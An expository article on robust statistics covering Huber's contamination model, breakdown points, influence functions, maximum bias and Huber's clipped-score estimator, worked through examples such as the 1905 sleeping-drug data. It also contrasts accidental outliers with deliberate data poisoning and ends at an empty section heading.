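# Robust statistics under contamination: breakdown points, benign outliers and attackers

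## Outliers and the contamination model

Robust statistics studies estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are wrong or when the assumptions behind a calculation hold only roughly. John Tukey, Peter Huber and Frank Hampel laid its foundations in the 1960s, after Tukey showed that some standard methods, including the ordinary average, lose much of their accuracy when data depart only slightly from the textbook model. They were mostly thinking of blunders and imperfect instruments. Statisticians and computer scientists have since applied the same mathematics to deliberately corrupted data, and they disagree about how well it fits that case.

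### Ten measurements and a typing error

Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reanalyzed data from a 1905 trial of two sleeping drugs. For each of ten patients, the data give the difference between the drugs in hours of extra sleep.

Two of the ten patients had a difference of 1.3 hours. Four had smaller differences (0.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2), and the other four had larger ones (1.4, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.6).

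An estimator is a rule that turns a sample like this into a guess at an unknown quantity, here the typical difference between the drugs. The mean is the sum of the numbers divided by ten. The median is the middle value or, with ten numbers, the point halfway between the fifth and sixth smallest. The 10% trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest tenths of the sample (here 0.0 and 4.6) and averages the rest.

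Suppose a clerk copying the list drops a decimal point and types 14 instead of 1.4, or makes a worse mistake and types 140.

| Estimator | List as recorded | 14 for 1.4 | 140 for 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.58 | 2.84 | 15.44 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.40 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Median | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

One wrong number out of ten can move the mean by any amount. The trimmed mean moves too, because the typo is now the largest number, so the rule cuts it instead of 4.6, and 4.6 comes back into the average. Making the typo even larger has no further effect. The median doesn't move in this case, but it can. If the clerk had typed 8 for 0.8, the median would have risen to 1.35, the highest value any single typo could produce.

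Such slips happen in real laboratories. The Analytical Methods Committee's *Robust Statistics* (1989), written for analytical chemists, works through 24 measurements of copper in wholemeal flour. Twenty-three lie between 2.2 and 5.28 micrograms per gram, and the other is 28.95, which the committee took to be 2.895 with a misplaced decimal point. The error raises the mean from 3.19 to 4.28 but the median only from 3.24 to 3.38. If the point were one place further off, giving 289.5, the mean would be 15.1 and the median would still be 3.38.

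The sleep data contained an outlier, 4.6, even before the typing error. Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, described outliers as "data that don't fit the pattern set by the majority of the data" and conceded that the concept has no clear boundary. A gross error is a wrong value with an ordinary cause, such as a misplaced decimal point, a copying mistake or the accidental measurement of a member of some other population. The typed 14 is both an outlier and a gross error, but we can't tell from the ten numbers alone whether the 4.6 is a mistake or one patient responded unusually well to one of the drugs. Hampel gives an example from surveying. When a marker suddenly seems to have moved, the reading may be bad, or the ground may have shifted, which would make the outlier the most important observation in the sample.

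Gross errors can also look like ordinary values. If a clerk types 1.8 for 1.4, no inspection of the list will reveal the mistake. Because appearance can't reliably separate good values from bad, the theory starts with a clean distribution, which the data would follow if nothing had gone wrong, and then lets a share of the data come from somewhere else.

### Huber's formula

In 1960, Tukey had already mixed a standard normal distribution (the bell curve) with a small share of values from a second normal distribution three times as wide. Hampel reported that with a 10% share of the wider curve, the efficiency of the mean drops to about 70%, so it needs roughly ten observations to do what the best method could do with seven. Few people would spot that much contamination by eye. According to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Tukey was worried about "indetectable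 or barely detectable non-normality", since people notice the obvious kind anyway.

In 1964 Huber kept the mixture and dropped the assumption about what the second ingredient looks like:

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH

F₀ is the clean distribution, H is the distribution of the bad values, and ε (epsilon) is the contamination fraction. The statistician samples from F, a blend of F₀ and H. Each observation independently comes from F₀ with probability 1 − ε and from H with probability ε, and the statistician sees its value but not which distribution it came from.

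*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes Huber's original version, in which F₀ is normal, ε is a known constant and H is unknown. The formula therefore limits how often bad values occur but not how extreme they are. The mean of F is (1 − ε) times the mean of F₀ plus ε times the mean of H. If the clean mean is 1.5 hours and ε is 0.1, bad values averaging 15 hours give F a mean of 2.85 hours, and bad values averaging 1,500 hours give it a mean of 151.35 hours.

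For ordinary accidents, a realistic ε is 5 to 10%, a share of wrong values that Hampel concluded was the rule rather than the exception. His evidence included a spot check of medical data in a clinic, which found 8 to 12% gross errors, and a study of seismogram readings, which found 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected ones. Some data sets are much cleaner, and Hampel also mentioned one of about 3,000 points in which an experienced analyst could find nothing wrong.

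Three details of the formula matter when the bad values may be someone's doing.

In Huber's model, ε is a probability, so the number of bad values in a sample varies. *Lecture Notes* (2019), on robust learning theory, uses this to distinguish Huber's model from models that fix the count. With ε = 0.1 and ten observations, a sample has no bad values about 35% of the time, exactly one about 39% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time. In large samples, the share of bad values settles close to ε.

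Hampel noted that theorists sometimes let the contaminating distribution H be completely arbitrary and sometimes require it to be symmetric, for mathematical convenience. Symmetric contamination spreads bad values evenly on both sides of the center, so it makes an estimate noisier without pushing it in any direction. Someone who wants to raise a number would not contaminate symmetrically, so a theorem that assumes a symmetric H doesn't cover the most obvious kind of tampering. A reader therefore has to check which version a given result uses.

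Huber's 1964 formula only adds bad values and never selectively removes good ones. If a clerk loses the decimal point in one entry out of ten, regardless of what the entry is, the data fit the formula exactly, and H is the distribution of ten times the clean value. Data from an instrument that fails only on high readings do not fit, even if the failure is accidental, because the remaining good data are missing their upper end and no longer follow F₀. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane, calls this removal of good data subtractive contamination and defines a general model in which bad values replace good ones.

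### A fixed ε and a vanishing one

The ε in Huber's formula is an ordinary finite number, such as 0.05 or 0.1, and it stays the same however much data the statistician collects. Writers on robust statistics often speak of small deviations, and sometimes of infinitesimal ones, which can mislead readers into thinking that ε is vanishingly small.

The word "infinitesimal" applies to the influence function, which Hampel introduced in 1968. The influence function is easily confused with Huber's model because its definition starts from a similar mixture, (1 − t)F + tΔₓ, where Δₓ puts all the bad values at a single point x. Hampel divides the resulting change in the estimate by t and lets t go to zero, which gives the effect per unit of contamination at x. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025), lecture notes by Po-Ling Loh, presents both definitions. Huber's model instead keeps ε fixed and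 lets H be any distribution. A result about the influence function therefore does not by itself establish what happens when a tenth of the data is bad. The breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far, like Huber's model, concerns finite fractions.

An estimator is consistent if its error goes to zero as the sample grows. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, describes Huber's model as quite pessimistic because a constant ε rules consistency out. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* explains why, using two candidates for the clean distribution, both normal with standard deviation 1, one centered at 0 and the other at 0.28. Taking the higher of the two curves at each point and multiplying by 0.9 gives a new curve that is a 10% contamination of either candidate. H fills in the right side if the clean center is 0, and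 the left side if it is 0.28. Even with a billion observations from this curve, a statistician cannot tell which candidate was the clean one, and any estimate will miss one of the two centers by at least 0.14.

### Who chooses H

The formula does not specify where H comes from. It could describe a tired clerk's mistakes or data planted by someone who wants a particular answer. The cases differ in who chooses H, what they know, and what they want.

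| | Who chooses H? | What do they know? | What do they want? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign outlier | Nobody; H is whatever slips, faults and mix-ups produce | Nothing | Nothing |
| Adversary | A device in a proof | The clean distribution, ε and the estimator; in some models the sample too | The largest error the model allows |
| Attacker | A real person or group | Whatever they have managed to find out | A result that serves their purpose |

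A benign outlier is a wrong value that arises unintentionally and without regard to the rest of the data or the estimator. "Benign" refers only to the value's origin, so a benign outlier can still do harm, as the mistyped 140 does when it ruins the mean.

The adversary is a proof device and doesn't imply that anyone is corrupting the data maliciously. An estimator works for every H exactly when it works for the worst H, so a mathematician can imagine an opponent who picks the worst one and show that the estimator still works. The idea goes back to the beginning of the field. *The main contributions of robust statistics to statistical science* (Ronchetti, 2020) describes Huber's 1964 paper as solving a game in which Nature picks a distribution near the assumed one and the Statistician picks an estimator.

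Adversaries differ in what they see before they act. Huber's adversary must choose H before the sample is drawn, and the observations are then drawn independently. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) calls this kind of adversary oblivious. An adaptive adversary sees the sample first. In the usual adaptive model, strong contamination, the adversary inspects all the data and may replace any ε fraction of it with arbitrary values (Kamath, 2024, *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*).

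The attacker is a real agent who corrupts data to reach a goal, which need not be the largest possible error. Suppose that a seller of the better sleeping drug wants the average advantage to come out at 2.0 hours instead of 1.58. Changing the 1.4 to 5.6 gives a mean of exactly 2.0, and the new value hardly stands out next to the genuine 4.6. Changing it to 140 would give a mean of 15.44, which would lead people to check the records. An attacker may also know less than the adversary in a proof, or have access to more of the data than ε allows. Deliberately corrupting data that someone will use to make an estimate or a model is usually called poisoning.

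### Three views of the attacker

Tukey, Huber and Hampel treated outliers mainly as accidents. In their view, robust methods give up a little accuracy on good data in return for protection when some of the data are bad, and are not meant for deliberate attackers.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Kamath belong to a more recent line of work, largely in computer science, on robust methods for data with many variables. They give poisoning as one reason to study contamination, and argue that a guarantee proved against the worst contamination covers every other kind, whether accidental or deliberate. Diakonikolas and Kane write that algorithms with this guarantee "will work against any kind of corruptions", provided that the corrupted share is not too large.

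Some researchers who study attacks on databases and machine-learning systems argue that an attacker can do things the contamination model leaves out. For instance, an intruder who can write to a database may alter every record slightly, so the model's bound on the fraction of bad data no longer holds.

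## How robustness to outliers is measured

People who disagree about attackers still measure robustness in the same three ways. Two of them, the breakdown point and the influence function, came up in the previous section. The third is maximum bias, the largest error that a given contamination fraction can cause. An estimator can do well on one measure and poorly on another, so calling it robust means little without naming the measure.

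### Counting bad values until the estimate breaks

Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his doctoral thesis of 1968 and published it in 1971. His definition concerns distributions, or in other words unlimited data. Write T(F) for the value that an estimator settles on when it receives endless data from a distribution F. Under Huber contamination, the largest error at a given ε is the largest distance between T((1 − ε)F₀ + εH) and T(F₀) over every possible H. For a robust estimator this distance is finite as long as ε is small. The breakdown point is the value of ε beyond which it is infinite. (Hampel's own version allowed every distribution within a given distance of F₀.)

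The mean has a breakdown point of 0 because, for any contamination fraction ε > 0, the contaminating distribution H can have a mean large enough to shift the overall mean by any amount. The breakdown point is 1/2 for the median and 0.1 for the 10% trimmed mean.

In 1983 David Donoho and Peter Huber defined a version of the breakdown point for a finite sample, without using probability distributions. It is based on the smallest number of bad values, k, that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points* (Serfling, 2009) describes two ways to introduce the bad values. Adding k of them to N good values makes the bad share k/(N + k), while replacing k of the N values makes it k/N.

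To illustrate replacement, the table gives the highest value each estimator can reach when someone may overwrite any k of the ten sleep measurements with any numbers.

| Values replaced | Mean | 10% trimmed mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.58 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| 1 | no limit | 1.88 | 1.35 |
| 2 | no limit | no limit | 1.60 |
| 3 | no limit | no limit | 2.10 |
| 4 | no limit | no limit | 3.50 |
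| 5 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

A single value can make the mean arbitrarily large because the mean depends on the sum of all the values. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values, so it excludes one enormous value but would include a second.

An attacker can raise the median most by replacing the lowest values with enormous ones. Each replacement removes a value from the bottom and adds one at the top, so the middle of the list moves up one place. After four replacements, the middle two values are 2.4 and 4.6, the largest genuine measurements, and the median is 3.5. After the fifth, one of the middle two is a bad value and the median can be anything. The breakdown points for these ten numbers are therefore 1/10, 2/10 and 5/10.

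Adding a value moves the middle up by only half a place, so breaking the median of ten values takes ten additions. For the median of N values, Serfling gives the general counts as N additions or (N + 1)/2 replacements, rounded down. With ten values, that means ten additions or five replacements, and either way half the resulting values are bad. The share of bad values needed can differ slightly between the two methods in small samples. For the mean of ten values it is 1/11 by adding and 1/10 by replacing, and for the median of 11 values it is 11/22 by adding and 6/11 by replacing. Some writers prefer adding because nobody has to decide which values to overwrite, and others prefer replacing because it keeps to the data set at hand. Serfling proved that the two shares have the same limit as the sample grows, which he said excuses authors who had compared one estimator's share by adding with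 another's by replacing.

*Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, defines the breakdown point as the largest share of bad values an estimator can tolerate, instead of the smallest share that breaks it. Under this definition, the mean has a breakdown point of 0 and the median of ten values has one of 4/10. The notes also show that the j-th smallest of n values can tolerate j − 1 or n − j bad ones, whichever is less, so the minimum and maximum tolerate none and the middle values tolerate the most.

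These definitions describe the worst case. The bad values may be any numbers, and in the replacement version they may also overwrite the good values whose loss does the most harm. If five of the ten sleep figures are bad, with three far above the rest and two far below, the fifth and sixth values in order are genuine and the median is fine. Its breakdown point is still 5/10, because other arrangements of five bad values can ruin it. Bad values that fall at random usually do much less harm, but the breakdown point does not reflect this.

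The breakdown point also ignores what happens to an estimate before it breaks down. With four of the ten values replaced, the median can reach 3.5 hours, which is higher than nine of the original measurements. If the median could not exceed 1.35 hours until a fifth value was replaced, its breakdown point would be the same.

### Why one half is the limit

Most sensible estimators of a center move with the data. If every patient's figure goes up by an hour, the mean, the median and the trimmed mean all go up by an hour. Statisticians call this translation equivariance:

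T(x₁ + a, …, xₙ + a) = T(x₁, …, xₙ) + a, for every shift a

*Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* gives a short proof that no such estimator can survive the corruption of half the sample. Suppose one could survive five bad values among the ten sleep figures. Then, for some number M, the estimate stays between −M and M no matter how any five of the figures are changed. If every figure in a copy of the list is raised by 3M, then by equivariance the estimate for the copy stays between 2M and 4M no matter how any five of its figures are changed.

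A mixed list of the five lowest original figures and the five highest raised ones differs from the original list in five places, so its estimate must lie between −M and M. It also differs from the raised copy in five places, so its estimate must lie between 2M and 4M. No number satisfies both, so the estimator can't exist.

If M is 1,000 hours, the mixed list has five values near 1 and five near 3,000, and either group could be the genuine one. For an estimator that shifts with the data, there is no basis for favoring the group near 1, because it would have to favor the other group if the whole problem were shifted. When the genuine values are in the majority, even by one, the median can stay close to them.

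Many estimators besides the median reach the limit of 1/2. An M-estimator picks the value T that minimizes the total penalty ρ(x₁ − T) + … + ρ(xₙ − T), where ρ is a function that grows with distance. Squared distance gives the mean, and plain distance gives the median. Huber's compromise squares small distances and grows linearly beyond a cutoff. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, showed that the breakdown point is 1/2 whenever ρ is symmetric and its slope never decreases and stays bounded. Some M-estimators give very distant values almost no influence. If their penalty is bounded, their breakdown point is typically slightly below 1/2.

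Serfling reports a breakdown point of about 0.29 for the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, well below the limit of one half. The estimator averages every pair of observations and takes the median of those averages. A pair is clean only if both its members are, so when a share ε of the observations is bad, only (1 − ε)² of the pairs are clean. The clean share of pairs falls to one half, where the median breaks down, when ε is about 0.29.

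A breakdown point near one half is fairly easy to get for a single list of numbers. It is harder to get in regression, which fits lines to data, and Huber later objected to pursuing it uncritically there.

### The small print

The proof depends on equivariance, and Davies and Gather (2005) argued in *Breakdown and Groups* that users of the breakdown point had forgotten this. Researchers had extended the concept to time series, nonlinear regression and other problems, almost always without an equivariance condition.

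Without the condition, a breakdown point of 1 is easy to reach. An estimator that always returns 0 never breaks. Davies and Gather give a less trivial example, which fits a line through the origin by ordinary least squares and limits the slope to between −n and n, where n is the number of data points. A slope outside this range is replaced by the nearer end. No data can push the estimate outside this range, so the breakdown point is 1. The estimator is also consistent, because the range widens as the data accumulate.

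Clamping the mean of the ten sleep figures in the same way would change the 15.44 that came from typing 140 to 10. The clamped mean formally never breaks, but after one typo it is still wrong by more than eight hours. Such a clamp can be reasonable when someone knows the range of possible values. A breakdown point of 1 is then correct, but it doesn't measure how wrong the estimate may be within that range.

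Some problems have too little symmetry for the equivariance argument that limits the breakdown point to one half. When estimating a proportion from yes-or-no data, the natural symmetry is the swap of yes and no, and estimators that respect it can reach a breakdown point of 1. The same happens in logistic regression, which models how the chance of a "yes" depends on other variables. The constant answer 0 respects the natural symmetries there, and Davies and Gather constructed another estimator that uses the data and does not break down until only a handful of the original points remain. They knew of no case where the highest breakdown point for reasonable estimators had been shown to be below 1 without an equivariance argument. A breakdown point of 40% may therefore mean very different things for estimating the mean of a list and for fitting a yes-or-no model, and one half is a meaningful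 yardstick only for the list.

The breakdown point can also depend on the sample. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives a list of 11 numbers in which 1.3 appears five times and 1.0, 1.1, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 appear once each. The median absolute deviation, a common robust measure of spread, is the median distance of the values from their own median. In this list the median is 1.3 and five of the distances are zero, so the measure is 0.2. Changing the 1.0 to 1.3 makes six of the 11 distances zero, and the measure falls to zero. This counts as breakdown because a zero spread is as useless as an infinite one. One bad value is therefore enough to cause breakdown in this list, whereas a list of 11 different values takes five.

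With several variables, the highest possible breakdown point can be lower. Some estimators of the center follow every rotation, stretch and shear of the data, so that the estimate changes in the same way as the points. For three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, symmetry requires such an estimator to give the middle of the triangle. If one corner is pulled away to any distance, the new triangle is a stretched copy of the first, so the estimate must move with it. One bad point in three therefore breaks every estimator of this kind. Davies and Gather note that in k dimensions the corresponding fraction is 1/(k + 1). This applies to particular arrangements of points, and for other samples they constructed estimators with a breakdown point of one half.

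Davies and Gather called the link between equivariance and breakdown fragile, even for a single list. Every equivariant estimator breaks on the six values 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ and 1.3 + λ as λ grows, because the second half is an exact copy of the first, shifted by λ. If 1.5 + λ becomes 1.51 + λ, the copy is no longer exact, and one can design equivariant estimators that do not break. The median still breaks on the altered list, but because of another property, which is that raising one value never lowers the median. The limit of one half still holds, since a worst-case measure needs only one arrangement that breaks the estimator.

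### The influence function

Hampel's other measure looks at the opposite end of the scale, where contamination is almost absent. For a share t of bad values at a single point x, the definition from the previous section reads:

IF(x) = lim (T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)) / t, as t → 0

If a distribution F has mean μ and a fraction t of it is replaced by a point mass at x, the mean becomes (1 − t)μ + tx, a change of t(x − μ). Dividing by t gives the influence of x on the mean, x − μ. Its size grows in proportion to the distance between x and μ and has no upper limit.

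For the median, let F be the standard normal distribution, with center 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose a fraction t of the mixture consists of bad values at some point above the center. Half of the mixture lies below the new median m. When t is small, that half contains only good values, so (1 − t)Φ(m) = 1/2, where Φ(m) is the share of a standard normal distribution below m. Φ(m) is therefore about 1/2 + t/2. The normal curve has height 0.399 at its center, so Φ(m) is also about 1/2 + 0.399m for small m. Setting 0.399m equal to t/2 gives m ≈ 1.25t.

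The influence of a bad value on the median is therefore 1.25 if it lies above the center and −1.25 if it lies below, however far away it is. In general, its size is 1/(2f), where f is the clean distribution's density at its median. If the clean data are sparse near the median, f is small and the influence is large, though still bounded.

The 10% trimmed mean falls between the mean and the median. For standard normal data, it discards values below −1.28 and above 1.28 and averages the remaining 80%, so a bad value at x between these cutoffs has influence x/0.8. Beyond the cutoffs, the size of the influence stays at 1.60. It doesn't drop to zero because discarding a bad value lets a good value from the same end back into the average, as happened with the 4.6 in the sleep data when the typo was discarded in its place. The trimmed mean therefore reacts more strongly than the median to a far outlier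 and less strongly to a bad value within about one standard deviation of the center.

The influence function also measures how precise an estimator is on clean data. *Short course on robust statistics* shows that, under suitable conditions, the function's average square over the clean distribution gives the estimator's large-sample variance. For normal data this variance is 1 for the mean, 1.06 for the trimmed mean and 1.57 for the median, so the median needs about 57% more observations than the mean to be equally precise.

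If an estimator has bounded influence, a very small fraction of contamination does little harm wherever the outliers lie. The harm may not grow in proportion to that fraction, so bounded influence doesn't guarantee little harm when a tenth of the data is contaminated. *Short course on robust statistics* repeats a rule of thumb from a textbook by Hampel and three colleagues, that approximating the error by multiplying the influence by the contamination fraction ε tends to be quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to half of it. For the median, those limits are about 12% and 25% contamination. The median's exact error is available for comparison.

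### Maximum bias

Maximum bias is the largest error that contaminating a fraction ε of the data can cause in an infinitely large sample. The mean has infinite maximum bias for every ε above zero. *Short course on robust statistics* derives a formula for the maximum bias of the median when the uncontaminated data follow a standard normal distribution.

The most harmful H puts all its values on one side, say above. Bad values on both sides would partly cancel out. The median b of the mixture then has only good values below it, and these make up half of the mixture:

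(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, so b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

Φ⁻¹ gives the point on the standard normal distribution below which a given share of values falls. At ε = 0.1 the share is 1/1.8, or 0.556, so the point is 0.14. The influence of 1.25 given earlier comes from the same equation when ε is very small.

Suppose that exactly a tenth of the data are bad and all of them are enormous. The trimmed mean's upper cut removes exactly those values. Its lower cut removes the lowest ninth of the good data, but no good data are cut from the top to balance this, so the average of what remains is 0.21. If slightly more than a tenth are bad, some enormous values remain after the cut and the error has no limit.

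| Contamination fraction ε | Mean | 10% trimmed mean | Median | Median, by influence × ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | no limit | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | no limit | 0.089 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| 0.10 | no limit | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | no limit | no limit | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 0.40 | no limit | no limit | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.49 | no limit | no limit | 2.06 | 0.61 |

The errors are in standard deviations of the clean data. For adult heights with a standard deviation of 7 centimeters, the median's largest error is about 1 centimeter at 10% contamination, 3 centimeters at 25% and almost 7 at 40%. All of these errors are consistent with a breakdown point of one half. Whether an error of 7 centimeters is tolerable depends on what the estimate is for, which the breakdown point doesn't take into account.

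The two robust estimators also approach their breakdown points differently. The trimmed mean's error stays modest up to 10% contamination and is unbounded beyond that. The median's error climbs steadily, passes two standard deviations at 49%, and becomes unbounded at 50%. The influence function's straight-line estimate of the median's error is good at 5%, about a quarter too low at 25%, and about half the true figure at 40%.

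In the derivation, the bad values cause the full error as long as they lie above b, so they don't have to be extreme. If the true center of the heights is 175 centimeters and a tenth of the data are bad, values of 177 centimeters move the median as far as values of 500 would, and a height of 177 doesn't look suspicious.

In the worst case, 10% contamination shifts the median by about 0.14 standard deviations, and collecting more data doesn't reduce that shift. The median's random error on clean data is about 1.25/√n standard deviations, so it equals the shift at roughly 80 observations and is a tenth of it at 8,000. All these figures are for Huber's model, which only adds bad values. The median can move further if someone can choose which good values to replace with bad ones.

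No translation-equivariant estimator has a smaller maximum bias than the median in this setting. At ε = 0.1, the median's worst error is 0.14, which equals the lower bound for any estimator given by the pair of normal curves in the previous section.

*Short course on robust statistics* proves that, for every ε below one half, no equivariant estimator has a smaller maximum bias than the median. Let b be the median's maximum bias. Scale the standard normal curve down by 1 − ε, keep the part to the left of b, and reflect it about b to make the right-hand side. The result is a proper distribution, symmetric around b. It is an ε-contamination of the standard normal because the reflected side is nowhere lower than the scaled-down curve it replaces. Its mirror image, symmetric around −b, is also an ε-contamination of the standard normal. The two distributions have the same shape and are 2b apart,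 so an equivariant estimator's answers on them must differ by 2b. The true center is 0 in both cases, so at least one answer must be off by b or more.

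## The view that outliers are accidents to insure against

The median has a small maximum bias, but on clean normal data it needs about 57% more observations than the mean to be equally precise. Huber thought this was too many for protection against the errors he expected, which were few, accidental and often hard to notice. He saw robustness as insurance and wanted a method that needed fewer extra observations.

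### Premium and protection

Buja and Künsch (2008), in *A Conversation with Peter Huber*, asked Huber whether accepting a loss up front as insurance was a very Swiss idea. He said the idea came from Frank Anscombe.

Anscombe's *Rejection of Outliers* (1960) studied rules for discarding suspicious readings, which scientists had argued about for over a century. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel said in 1838 that he had never thrown out an observation just for lying far from the rest. In 1884, Wright advised rejecting anything more than about 3.4 standard deviations out. Later authors treated such rules as significance tests, which ask whether chance alone could have produced the odd value. Anscombe objected that a chemist doing routine analyses already believes that bad readings occur and only wants protection from them.

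Anscombe compared a rule for rejecting outliers to a householder's fire insurance and asked what the premium is, how much protection the policy gives, and how much danger of fire there really is. The premium is the percentage by which the rule increases the variance of the estimate when every observation is good. The protection is the reduction in variance, or in mean squared error, when some observations are bad. Anscombe thought a householder with a moderate premium and good protection needn't worry much about the exact danger of fire.

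Anscombe assumed that whatever spoils one observation does not affect its neighbors and is unrelated to the reading that a sound measurement would have given. These assumptions come close to defining a benign outlier. He wrote that all earlier published work on outliers shared them and that they might fail in practice.

### Two bad values in a thousand

Tukey's 1960 example was an argument for insuring against outliers even when the data are good. In 1914 the astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended measuring the spread of observations by their mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the center. Ronald Fisher replied in 1920 that the standard deviation, which squares the distances first, is 12% more efficient for normal data. Tukey compared the two measures on his mixture of a normal curve with one three times as wide. *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures* (Huber, 2009)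 reports that Eddington's measure is better whenever ε, the share of observations from the wider curve, is between 0.002 and 0.5.

The arithmetic is short. With a clean standard deviation of 1, the mixture has an average square of 1 + 8ε, an average fourth power of 3(1 + 80ε), and an average absolute value of √(2/π) × (1 + 2ε). In large samples, the squared relative error of each measure, multiplied by n, is:

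Standard deviation: ¼ × [3(1 + 80ε)/(1 + 8ε)² − 1]

Mean absolute deviation: (π/2) × (1 + 8ε)/(1 + 2ε)² − 1

At ε = 0 these come to 0.50 and 0.57, which is Fisher's result. They are equal when ε is about 0.0018. At 1% contamination, Eddington's measure is 1.4 times as efficient as the standard deviation, and at 5% it is twice as efficient. The standard deviation loses efficiency because its precision depends on the fourth powers of the deviations, and tripling a deviation multiplies its fourth power by 81.

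Contamination at the crossing point is too slight to notice. A sample of a thousand observations would include about two from the wide curve. On average, the mixture would have 3.3 values beyond three standard deviations, compared with 2.7 in a clean normal sample of the same size.

Real data usually contain much more contamination than the 0.2% Tukey's argument needs. Besides the clinic and the seismograms, Hampel cited an estimate of about 10% "wild shots" in engineering data, and the industrial statistician Cuthbert Daniel's view that anything from under 1% up to 20% was usual in his field. Huber gave a range of 1 to 10% for real data. These figures are old, and some reached print secondhand (the clinic's spot check was a remark at a conference), so they support only a rough range.

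Careful measurement doesn't prevent heavy tails. Hampel noted that samples of several thousand points from astronomy and geodesy, which should be the best examples of the normal curve, have slightly but definitely longer tails. In a study of nine long series of careful observations, Harold Jeffreys found errors that fitted t-distributions with about 5 to 9 degrees of freedom, which look like the normal curve in the middle but have heavier tails. For such data the mean is 80 to 93% efficient and the standard deviation 40 to 83%, but a statistician who assumes normal errors would believe both are 100% efficient.

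### Capping the pull of each observation

Huber's policy was an M-estimator, the kind that minimizes a total penalty ρ. Write ψ for the slope of ρ, which statisticians call the score function. The estimate T is then the value at which the scores cancel out:

ψ(x₁ − T) + … + ψ(xₙ − T) = 0

Each observation pulls the estimate toward itself with a force ψ. For the mean, the force equals the distance, so a far value pulls very hard. For the median, every observation pulls equally hard and only its side matters. Huber's clipped score follows the mean up to a cutoff k and then stops growing:

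ψ(x) = x if |x| ≤ k, and k or −k beyond that

In the sleep data, with a cutoff of one hour, the scores sum to zero at an estimate of T = 1.40. The values 0.0 and 4.6 have scores of −1 and 1. If the clerk types 140 for 1.4, the bad value also has a score of 1, and the estimate moves to 1.54. Typing 14 or 14,000 gives the same estimate.

A large cutoff k gives an estimate close to the mean, which loses little efficiency on clean data but protects poorly against outliers, and a cutoff near zero gives one close to the median.

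### The game against Nature

Huber treated the choice of ψ as a game, which Donoho and Montanari describe in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015). The statistician picks ψ to minimize the estimate's asymptotic variance, which is n times its variance in a large sample of n observations. Nature picks H, which can be any symmetric distribution, to maximize that variance. The mean of clean normal data with standard deviation 1 has an asymptotic variance of 1, so an asymptotic variance of 1.5 means that an estimate needs 50% more observations to be as precise.

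For an M-estimator and a symmetric distribution F, the payment is:

V = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])²

E is the average over F, and ψ′ is the slope of the score. The numerator measures how much the pulls vary from sample to sample. The denominator measures how quickly the total pull changes as T changes, and a quicker change determines T more precisely.

Suppose the statistician has picked the clipped score with cutoff k. A bad value outside the interval from −k to k adds k² to the numerator's average, which is the most it can add, and nothing to the denominator's, because the score is flat there. *Short course on robust statistics* uses this to bound the payment. With E₀ for the average over the clean normal curve:

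V ≤ [(1 − ε)E₀[ψ²] + εk²] / [(1 − ε)E₀[ψ′]]²

The asymptotic variance reaches the bound when all the contamination lies outside [−k, k]. For ε = 0.1 and k = 1.14, E₀[ψ²] is 0.601 and E₀[ψ′] is 0.746, so the bound is 0.671/0.450, or 1.49.

Now suppose that Nature moves first. Every smooth distribution has a Fisher information, I, which measures how much one observation reveals about the center. No well-behaved estimator can have an asymptotic variance below 1/I, so Nature does best with the distribution that has the least information. Huber found its density, where φ is the standard normal curve:

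f(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k

f(x) = (1 − ε)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k

The middle is the clean curve scaled down, and the tails fall off exponentially from the points where it stops. Total probability must be 1, which links k to ε:

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε)

At ε = 0.1 the right side is 0.111 and the solution is k ≈ 1.14. When the density f is known, the best score is −f′/f, the maximum likelihood score. For this f, it equals x in the middle, −k in the left tail and k in the right tail, which is the clipped score. The information is 0.9 × 0.746 = 0.671, so the smallest asymptotic variance the statistician can achieve is 1/0.671 = 1.49.

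With the clipped score, the estimator's asymptotic variance is at most 1.49 for every distribution Nature can choose, and no estimator has a variance below 1.49 under this distribution. Neither player gains by switching alone, so the pair is a saddlepoint.

The table sets the payments beside those for the mean and the median.

| Estimator | Clean normal data | 10% from a curve three times as wide | Worst symmetric 10% |
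| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.80 | no limit |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.80 | 1.94 |
| Clipped score, k = 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.31 | 1.49 |

In Anscombe's terms, the clipped score charges a premium of 8% where the median charges 57%, and it also gives better protection.

The statistician doesn't have to know ε accurately. The best cutoff is about 1.95 for 1% contamination and 1.40 for 5%. If someone used the cutoff for 5% and the data had 10% contamination of the worst kind, the variance would be 1.51 instead of the 1.49 given by the best cutoff for 10%. On clean data, the variance would be only 5% above the minimum. According to Huber's essay on Tukey, Tukey held that efficiencies between 90 and 100% are nearly the same to the person using a method.

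### What Nature's best move looks like

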